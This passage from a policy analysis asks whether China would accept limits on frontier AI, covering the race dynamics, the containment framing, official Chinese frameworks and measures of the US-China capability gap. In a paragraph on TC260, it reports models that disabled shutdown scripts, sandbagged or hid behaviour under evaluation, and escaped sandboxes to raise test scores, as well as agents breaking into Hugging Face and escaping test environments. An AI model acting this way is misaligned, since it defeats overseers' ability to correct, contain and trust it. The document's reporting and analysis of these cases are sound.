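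- Each competitor chooses its own safety level. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms, which suits it better, since in the United States private companies make most of these choices.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing state's AI could also escape human control.

The model also partly supports the softening view. If the two teams could bind themselves to full precautions, the leader would still win, with a payoff of 1, and the follower would get 0.5. The deal would gain the leader 0.2 and the follower 0.1 when the lead is large, but 0.9 and 0.45 when it is small, so near-equals benefit far more. They would again need monitoring, because a follower that secretly cut its precautions just enough to win would gain about 0.45 when close, compared with about 0.1 when far behind.

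*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested similar ideas on people. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. Their appetite for risk did not explain these choices on its own. People playing a game are a poor substitute for governments, but if officials react the same way, a Chinese advance could alarm Washington even if it calms Beijing.

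*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even a selfish state should hold back from the race to artificial general intelligence, because racing makes its opponent more likely to race too. The paper rejects the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But a government that still sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma will race anyway, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Each government would then know less about the other's precautions, so it could more easily suspect a trick behind any proposal to slow down.

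### Restricted releases as an exclusive club

A safety measure can reinforce the containment framing even when it requires nothing of China. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, but declined to release it to the public because people could misuse it. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws.

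Access had gone to the American and British governments and to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Google. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, called this "an exclusive AI club" and an attempt to preserve technological leadership (Li (2026), in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*). Li described the episode as a comprehensive escalation of technological containment and concluded that China needed its own "independent and controllable" technology.

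*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, describes events in June that made this reading easier to defend. On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme from about 40 organisations to about 150, including NATO. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers. The Fudan analysis also cites a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations.

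Anthropic's stated reason for restricting the release is still a good one. Most of the flaws the model had found were unpatched, so a general release would have given attackers a list of targets. But a restricted release first protects those with access, and it gives them a capability that others lack. A Chinese official responsible for power grids or banks could fully accept that the danger is real and resent being left out for that reason.

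Li uses "containment" loosely, however. Withholding a model does not stop Chinese developers from training their own, and it costs the American company sales. Li's objection is closer to the old complaint about exclusive groups than to a complaint about limits on China. Withholding models can still lead to pressure for such limits. Geopolitechs points out that if Washington reviews its most dangerous models before release, American releases will slow and Chinese models will catch up faster, so Washington has a strong incentive to ask Beijing for similar checks. Washington would then be asking China to accept checks that would actually slow it down, just after shutting it out.

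Catching up would change this dispute more than the others. Once a Chinese company builds a model as dangerous as Mythos, being denied access to the American one will hurt China less. Beijing will also have to decide who may use the Chinese model. If it restricts access, it will find it harder to call the same precaution containment when Americans take it.

### Whether Beijing would trade the framing away

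People who expect softening can accept much of the instrumental version and still draw the opposite conclusion. If Beijing keeps the framing because it is useful, for example as a bargaining position, it should give it up when someone offers something more useful in exchange. Kastner, Pearson and Rector's argument about rising powers suggests that China could demand larger concessions once no agreement could work without China.

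Yuyuantantian has already shown how quickly the tone can change. On 1 October, a month after setting its conditions and a week after Xi's scheduled visit to Washington, it published an article on the "low-hanging fruit" of cooperation (CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026)). It said that the prospects were better than they had been months earlier, that both sides were willing, and that experts already agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on preventing misuse. But it also asked who would write the rules, and warned that standards made under American leadership without China would struggle to win acceptance.

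The shift is evidence that the framing can change, but the measured gap can hardly have moved much in a month. Diplomacy is the more likely cause, and that fits the descriptive version at least as well as the softening view. The areas of agreement also do not limit anyone's models.

Tong Zhao, a specialist in nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, offers better support for a link between the framing and China's rank. He told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. China's "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have left officials wary of deals that could slow the country's development or keep it in second place. If that wariness explains their reluctance, catching up should reduce it, though the memory of the treaties may outlast the gap in benchmark scores.

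A trade would also need American support, and many Americans reject the obvious offer, which is access to chips. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the United States should not exchange chip access for promises about risks that cross borders, and should keep the safety talks separate from the economic contest. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts fear that Congress or a later president could undo an agreement after China had made its concessions. Chips already delivered would be safer for Beijing than a promise of future licences, but Washington would then have made its concession first.

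## The view that perceived danger matters more than rank

A third view is that China will accept restraint when its leaders believe that advanced AI threatens the country or the Communist Party's control of it. People who expect China's position to soften emphasize its rank in AI, and their opponents emphasize American policy or what Beijing gains from a grievance. On the third view, all of these factors are secondary. Chinese leaders could come to see AI as a threat while the country is still a year behind the United States, and they might never see it that way even if China takes the lead.

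In the freeze model discussed earlier, greater fear could lead both states to accept a freeze without any change in their rank. The trailing state that hoped to make up 10 months refused a freeze, but it would accept if it came to consider the danger worse than giving up that gain. If its rival felt the same, both would accept in every case in that table, including the one where a leader expected to pull further ahead.

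But the model includes only the danger that a freeze would remove. A government can be very afraid of AI and still think a freeze would do nothing about what it fears, and this distinction matters a lot in China's case.

### Which fears would justify restraint

The Party fears losing political control as well as the technical failure known as loss of control. AI can threaten the Party's rule even when the technology works properly, for example when a chatbot helps a user fabricate a scandal about a provincial leader. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Thorbecke writes that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is that people could use AI to tear society apart before any rogue agent killed them. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, likewise concludes that the Party worries mainly about its hold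 on the political process.

A freeze on frontier development would do little about persuasive AI-written text, because existing models already produce it cheaply and would go on doing so. Beijing can handle that problem at home by registering models, censoring their output and blocking foreign services, none of which requires American consent. But an AI system that escaped its developers could damage China from a data centre abroad, where Chinese regulators have no power. That would give Beijing a reason to want limits on American developers, and it could hardly get them without accepting limits on its own developers.

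Chinese officials also fear what a rival could do with AI that works perfectly. In April 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an editorial in Qiushi, the Party's leading theory journal. According to Trivium China (2026), a research firm, Chen listed the technology contest between great powers as one of six threats facing China, and pointed to the use of AI for target recognition and combat operations in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. This fear is probably the least helpful for restraint, since the natural response is to build faster.

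Evidence that AI systems are hard to control could alarm Chinese officials who have never considered human extinction, because such systems could also evade censorship. China tests models before release partly to keep out forbidden political content, and a model that can recognise a test and hide its behaviour could pass. An agent that ignores its developer's instructions could also ignore the censor's.

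### Warnings from scientists

Some of China's best-connected AI experts wanted limits on AI well before the gap narrowed. In May 2024 Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*. They warned that unchecked progress could end in human extinction, and wanted governments to be ready to halt development when a system showed worrying capabilities. Yao has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Xue has led an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. In March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing, Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists had agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

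Zeng Yi, who ran the 2023 survey on the pause letter and now heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, is blunter. Guancha.cn reported that Zeng told the World Peace Forum, a security conference in Beijing, in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed. State media give Zeng ample coverage. At the start of the year, the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published a dialogue between Zeng and one of its commentators on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence (Peng and Zeng (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*).

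It is harder to say whether any of this reaches policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which covers the views of three other prominent researchers, repeats Matt Sheehan's argument that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi and that a wider "world of ideas" helps to inspire and shape it. That is plausible, but scientists who sign international statements are not a random sample of the people officials listen to.

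The same circle of experts gained an institution in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association launched around the time of the Paris AI summit. Its founders meant it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and gave foreign institutes a contact in China. But it has no power to stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

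### Loss of control enters official guidance

Chinese regulators began addressing the risk of losing control of AI at about the same time as the scientists. In September 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw the first AI Safety Governance Framework. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the 2025 edition, they added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and they made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to protect human survival.

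These dates support the danger view. Although China was well behind the United States in 2024, its officials wrote down a scenario that many Western governments still considered science fiction.

The third edition came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), drafted by the national standards committee TC260, describes loss of control as something that has begun to happen. Its preface warns of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve their own ability to improve themselves, and asks people to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human prediction and control.

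TC260 also collects reported cases. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Models also broke out of their isolated environment and into real systems to raise a test score. The committee names nobody, but the last case closely matches the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chinese models can do similar things. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Reuters report.

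All of this appears alongside the containment framing. TC260 lists an interrupted supply chain among the inherent safety risks of AI, directly after faulty software components. It says "certain countries" cause this by using technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and maliciously cut off chips, software and tools. A nearly identical clause appeared in the 2024 edition, so the complaint about Washington hardly changed over two years, while the warnings about runaway AI became much more concrete.

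The framework does not amount to restraint either. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that the framework is guidance, not law, and TC260 still makes innovation and development the top priority. The framework's most promising line for arms control is only a promise to study shared norms for catastrophic AI risks.

In May 2026, several Chinese agencies issued more practical guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour, and at recovering from it. They leave the final decision with the user and set no limit on training.

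### The security minister's six risks

On 13 September, the day before the new framework came out, Chen Yixin published an article on AI in the internet regulator's journal. Chen runs China's main intelligence and secret police agency, so his article is probably better evidence of what worries the Party than any statement signed by scientists.

Chen listed six risks. The top one was the threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" from hostile forces that use AI to mass-produce rumours and stir up confrontation. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation with commentary, connects this to the Party's own position, because text that seems human and costs almost nothing to produce at industrial scale could undermine its leadership. Martin lists the other five as cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology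 controls and monopolies, algorithmic decisions in "social governance", and military uses of AI.

Only the risk from algorithmic decisions resembles loss of control, and even there the worry seems to be about how officials use the technology. On cyberattacks, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade". The danger is that some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk and use them to attack China's infrastructure. Building a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would be a more obvious response to that danger than a freeze.

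Chen's remedies fit that reading. The minister wants China to quickly build a system for preventing and controlling AI risks. China Daily put that demand in its headline, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But he also calls AI the main arena of technological competition and wants to use the state's power to mobilise resources for a leap in Chinese capabilities. In Cowhig's translation, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

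So the Party-control argument is right about what frightens the Party, but that fear mostly leads to more control at home. It could still indirectly support AI restraint. A state that already makes companies register their models has most of the administrative system it would need to hold one back, and a security ministry that distrusts AI would be a useful ally for anyone in Beijing who wanted to use that system for that purpose.

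### The Qiushi article

Two months later, Qiushi published a much starker warning in an article under the name Qing Yuan on the practical challenges of governing AI globally (Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). It appeared in issue 22 of 2026 on 16 November, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen.

The warning comes at the end of a passage on risks that cross borders. Qing Yuan starts with faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan is more alarmed that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. That phrase usually means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. According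 to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, some Chinese readers take the words (智能爆发) more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". On that reading, the passage is less closely tied to Western debates, but it still describes a threat to human survival.

Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage such risks alone, and attributes countries' failure to manage them together to slow negotiations, overlapping forums, weak enforcement and, most pointedly, geopolitics. Qing Yuan says that certain countries stretch the idea of national security, impose repeated unilateral export controls, and bypass the United Nations to form small, club-like groups, and that as a result trust between the major powers keeps falling and cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment makes little progress.

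Qing Yuan uses the old complaint about containment to explain why the danger goes unmanaged. If export controls prevent countries from assessing the risk together, then the greater the risk, the stronger the case against the controls. Growing alarm would then give Beijing another reason to complain, whereas the danger view usually assumes that a frightened government will stop caring about containment.

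A more generous reading is that Qing Yuan had something new and uncomfortable to say and wrapped it in familiar phrases, since complaints about small circles are close to compulsory in a Party journal. It isn't possible to tell from the text alone whether this is right. Either way, Qing Yuan's objection differs from Zhou Hongyi's in 2023. Zhou thought lack of development was the greatest danger, whereas Qing Yuan worries about unequal limits and who makes the rules, and never argues that slowing down would be a mistake in itself.

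In the article, Qing Yuan proposes to stop technology from running ahead of governance by speeding up governance, with better tools for detecting risks, tracing flaws and spotting fakes, rather than by asking anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan also calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, without specifying where they lie, and wants industry to have room to experiment and every state to choose its own way of regulating. International cooperation would begin with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This is a sensible way to repair a bad relationship, but it is a very slow response to a threat to human survival, and it leaves the most dangerous systems until last.

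The Global Times had similarly separated the danger from the remedy in September. Cowhig (2026) records in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* that on September 10 Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. A few days later, the newspaper attacked a plan by Anthropic's chief executive for a slowdown. Its editors apparently did not object to the idea that AI might kill everyone, but they did object to an American plan for preventing it that included tighter controls on China.

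### How much weight the article can bear

Sheehan called the Qiushi passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a shift in policy. Qiushi's editors would be unlikely to print a warning about human survival if the leadership considered the idea ridiculous. But the leadership can allow such a warning without deciding to act on it, and the article announces no new measure.

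The Party's journals have published conflicting views. In June 2026 Qiushi's website carried *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article from Hongqi Wengao, a sister journal of Party theory. In it, Yang Jianlei treats panic about machines replacing humans as a misconception that comes from not understanding the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang argues that AI has no consciousness or values of its own and is a tool of production in the Marxist sense. He also expects foreign restrictions to push China towards its own breakthroughs. The two articles were published five months apart. Opinion may have changed between them, and the Hugging Face intrusion would be a good reason for that, but it is just as likely that Party theorists are still arguing.

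Chinese laboratories treat self-improving AI as a goal. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In 2024, Yao and other scientists wanted to rule out roughly this kind of self-improvement without human approval, and TC260 warned about it in September. So far the warnings do not seem to have made the companies more cautious.

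One explanation is that the companies believe in powerful AI but not in AI that humans could lose control of. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and laboratories did not take the prospect of artificial general intelligence very seriously. It is jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to level off at about the ability of a skilled worker has good reason to automate research and little reason to fear an intelligence explosion.

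The best evidence that fear is turning into interest in limits comes from private conversations. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, published three days after the Qiushi article, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report that some influential people in China's AI policy community are increasingly concerned about frontier risks and see slowing down as one possible response. They say the wider community is sceptical of a slowdown, which they distinguish from rejecting it, but is "in no way embracing" the idea. Outsiders cannot check what those people said or how much influence they have. But the danger view depends on such a group existing, and a serious accident could strengthen that group very quickly.

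When Chinese regulators do consider limiting a frontier model, they seem to have other dangers in mind. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Reuters reported on 7 July that they were considering restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Limiting release in this way would be a form of restraint, but Chinese developers could still train such models and Chinese customers could still use them.

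## How close Chinese AI is to the frontier

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American ones in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Within a week, British and American government testers had found it well behind the leading American models at hacking. Both reports were accurate but covered different abilities, as conflicting claims about the gap often do.

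If China is close on some measures only, the softening view has had only a partial test.

### What each measure captures

The most widely quoted figures come from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best American model in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, had 1,464. Stanford HAI gives the difference as 2.7% and considers the gap "effectively closed".

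The percentage means little, because a chess rating has no natural zero. The difference of 39 points does mean something. Under the standard chess formula, a player who is *d* points ahead can expect to win this share of games:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For 39 points the share is 56%, so voters would pick the American model only a little more often than the Chinese one.

In May 2023, GPT-4 scored more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). With a gap of more than 300 points, voters would prefer GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. Some press reports, including *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026), mistakenly give GPT-4's score as the gap. By the same formula, a gap that large would mean the Chinese model won about one vote in 1,800.

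Arena measures which answers people prefer. When two models handle an everyday question well, people vote on style, and when a question is very hard, most voters cannot tell which answer is right. Companies can also tune a model to please Arena's voters, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that some rankings partly reflect such tuning.

Benchmarks test models on fixed sets of tasks with known answers, so scores do not depend on popularity. In 2023, the gap between US and Chinese models on major benchmarks was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web (2026). But the questions can appear in a model's training data, and a review of nine popular benchmarks, cited by Stanford HAI, found that between 2% and 42% of the questions were invalid.

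Whoever builds an index from several benchmarks chooses how much each one counts. One of the most popular indexes, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 58% of the weight to short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out several steps with tools, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, thinks the index is a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability.

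Epoch AI, an American research institute, tries to measure general ability with a method from school testing. It treats models as pupils and benchmarks as exam questions, then estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses a simple version of the same method. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of solving the task is:

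1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

Analysts can then convert an ability score into a lag in months. They usually measure how long ago an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. They can also estimate a forward-looking lag, which is how long China will need to reach today's American level. scaling01 considers this estimate more uncertain because it depends on guesses about future chips, talent and research. The forward-looking lag matters more to a government deciding whether to accept a freeze.

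Government evaluators can use private tasks that no developer has trained on, and they test dangerous abilities that companies often leave out of their announcements. Chinese readers have some reason to distrust CAISI, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

### From R1 to DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released R1, a *reasoning model*, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI already had one, called o1. R1 impressed researchers because DeepSeek had trained it so simply.

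Training of this kind usually needs a second model, a critic, to estimate how good each answer is likely to be. DeepSeek's method, known as GRPO, does without one. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a fixed rule, such as whether the final number is correct, gives each answer a reward *r*. Training then reinforces each answer according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

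advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model strongly towards whatever it did in the two successful attempts.

The widely reported training cost of about $5.6 million is for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers V3's official training but excludes earlier research, failed experiments, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. It is a fair measure of how efficient V3's training was, but it greatly understates what a rival would have to spend to reach the same point.

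Investors were alarmed anyway, and American technology companies temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in market value, according to Stanford HAI. In February 2025, R1 was only 5 Arena points behind o1, so voters comparing the two would be expected to choose each about half the time.

Chinese critics of the chip controls could easily argue from R1 that the controls were failing, since a company working with second-best chips had nearly matched OpenAI. Yang Jianlei later used similar logic in Hongqi Wengao to predict Chinese breakthroughs. This argument weakens the complaint about containment, because a policy that fails to hold China back does it little harm. Chinese writers can still make both arguments if they object to Washington's intentions rather than the policy's results.

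After R1, the two countries stayed close on Arena, but the gap widened on Epoch AI's index, which sets GPT-5 at 150 points. Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.3 in July 2025. At the end of the year, the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were still at about 145, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. OpenAI's o3 had passed the Chinese level in April, so China ended the year about eight months behind. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, but they show no clear Chinese progress between July and December. Epoch AI estimates that China's lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

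In January 2026 some leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) gave China only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). They blamed a lack of resources and American chip controls. One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. That may well be true, but the Epoch AI scores suggest that their assessment was also right.

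DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of the results explain the difference. They are the percentages of tasks solved by V4 Pro and by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
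|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

The two models are almost level on contest mathematics but far apart on the two private tests and on hacking. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on material close to the public questions. The public tests may also have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones, since no model can lead by much when all of them score 96%. Either way, the tests on which the models look equal are the least informative.

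CAISI combines the results into ratings of 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro. On its scale, if V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. But among American models of similar ability to V4 Pro, CAISI found that only GPT-5.4 mini competed with it on cost, and V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

### Kimi K3 and the months after it

The gap between Chinese and American AI narrowed quickly in the summer of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that, through most of 2025, the best open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed American ones in hacking. Its newer estimate was four to seven months, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed most like an American model released 4.3 months earlier. Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap as a percentage shortfall in performance. ChinaTechNews.com's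 *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that this shortfall had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June.

Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. It was by far the largest open-weight model. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) noted that it also cost much less to run than the leading American models. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, in which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agent skills. None of the 35 tested hacking, biology or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

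scaling01's estimates show how much depends on the yardstick. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was about 1.5 months behind the American frontier. On Epoch AI's index, for which scaling01 calculated a preliminary score, it was about 5.3 months behind. The trends also point to different futures. If they continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the first index in late 2027 and would never do so on the second.

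Chinese models compared worst with American ones on tests of hacking. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven. In another test, each model tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and K3 in none. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

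ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Yet in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap had reached a record low of about 3%. These results use different measures and need not conflict. If several American models pass a Chinese one by small margins, its rank can fall several places while the percentage gap hardly changes.

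China Daily's experts disagreed about how to describe China's position. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said China had been two to three years behind until DeepSeek's breakthrough, and two to three months behind since then. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government telecoms research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who co-founded Zhipu, said China still had to catch up in high-end chips, basic AI design and original breakthroughs.

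Zhang's figure matches the index on which China does best. CAISI and Epoch AI found a longer lag for almost the whole period since R1. The January warnings and Zhang's optimism may both partly reflect their audiences, since companies asking for chips gain from sounding weak and a state newspaper prefers good news. The test results best fit the view of Tang and Yu, who think Chinese AI is nearly equal in everyday use but short of the means to move ahead.

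### Compute and chip supply

In May 2025, Lennart Heim argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that this would matter less than people feared because the United States had far more and better AI chips. He was too optimistic about Chinese models, at least by Epoch AI's measure, but his point about chips holds. According to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by the American law and policy journal Just Security, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%.

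Benchmarks measure how well a single copy of a model performs, but a country's compute determines how many copies it can run, how fast they work and how many experiments its researchers can try before the next model. Two countries with equally good models could therefore get very different amounts of work from them.

Chinese companies have three ways to get more compute, and each has its limits. They can buy Chinese chips, but Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told Egypt Independent that AI developers "can't get the volume", partly because American restrictions also stop Chinese chipmakers from expanding. According to Yu, Chinese chips also use different software systems, so developers spend more time adapting their models. Companies can import the American chips that Washington permits, such as Nvidia's H200, but Beijing was slow to clear the imports, apparently because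 it also wants to build up its own chip industry. They can also smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, lists both practices and still describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing.

DeepSeek V4 shows that China's independence from American chips is incomplete. DeepSeek adapted the model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. But American officials say the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. DeepSeek's report on V4 does not name the training chips.

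### Learning from American models

*Distillation* means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes this and similar cases from more than 300 Chinese documents. Distillation lets a developer pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it, which is especially attractive when chips are scarce.

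A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, K3's poor hacking results give the accusation some support. This may be because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a developer copying their answers would collect few about hacking.

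scaling01 noticed that since the autumn of 2025 Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. Distillation could be the cause. But it is generally easier to follow than to lead, and a developer can also train towards the kinds of task on a popular index. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these contributed.

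Distillation is not illegal, although American companies' terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique. Chinese officials told their American counterparts much the same in July 2026 and said they were open to acting against genuine theft of intellectual property. So the American effort to stop distillation has already given Chinese commentators another restriction to criticize.

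A country that reaches parity by learning from the leader's models depends on the leader to keep producing better ones and to keep them accessible. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

### Unreleased models and faster research

All these comparisons use models that companies let outsiders test. Anthropic's employees had some version of the restricted Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. scaling01 estimates that Mythos would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. At its recent pace, Moonshot would reach that level in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the Mythos announcement. On the broader Chinese trend, the lag would be 11 months.

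scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so close partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models while the legal position of such releases was unclear. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. But scaling01 thinks American laboratories test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could hide another month of their lead.

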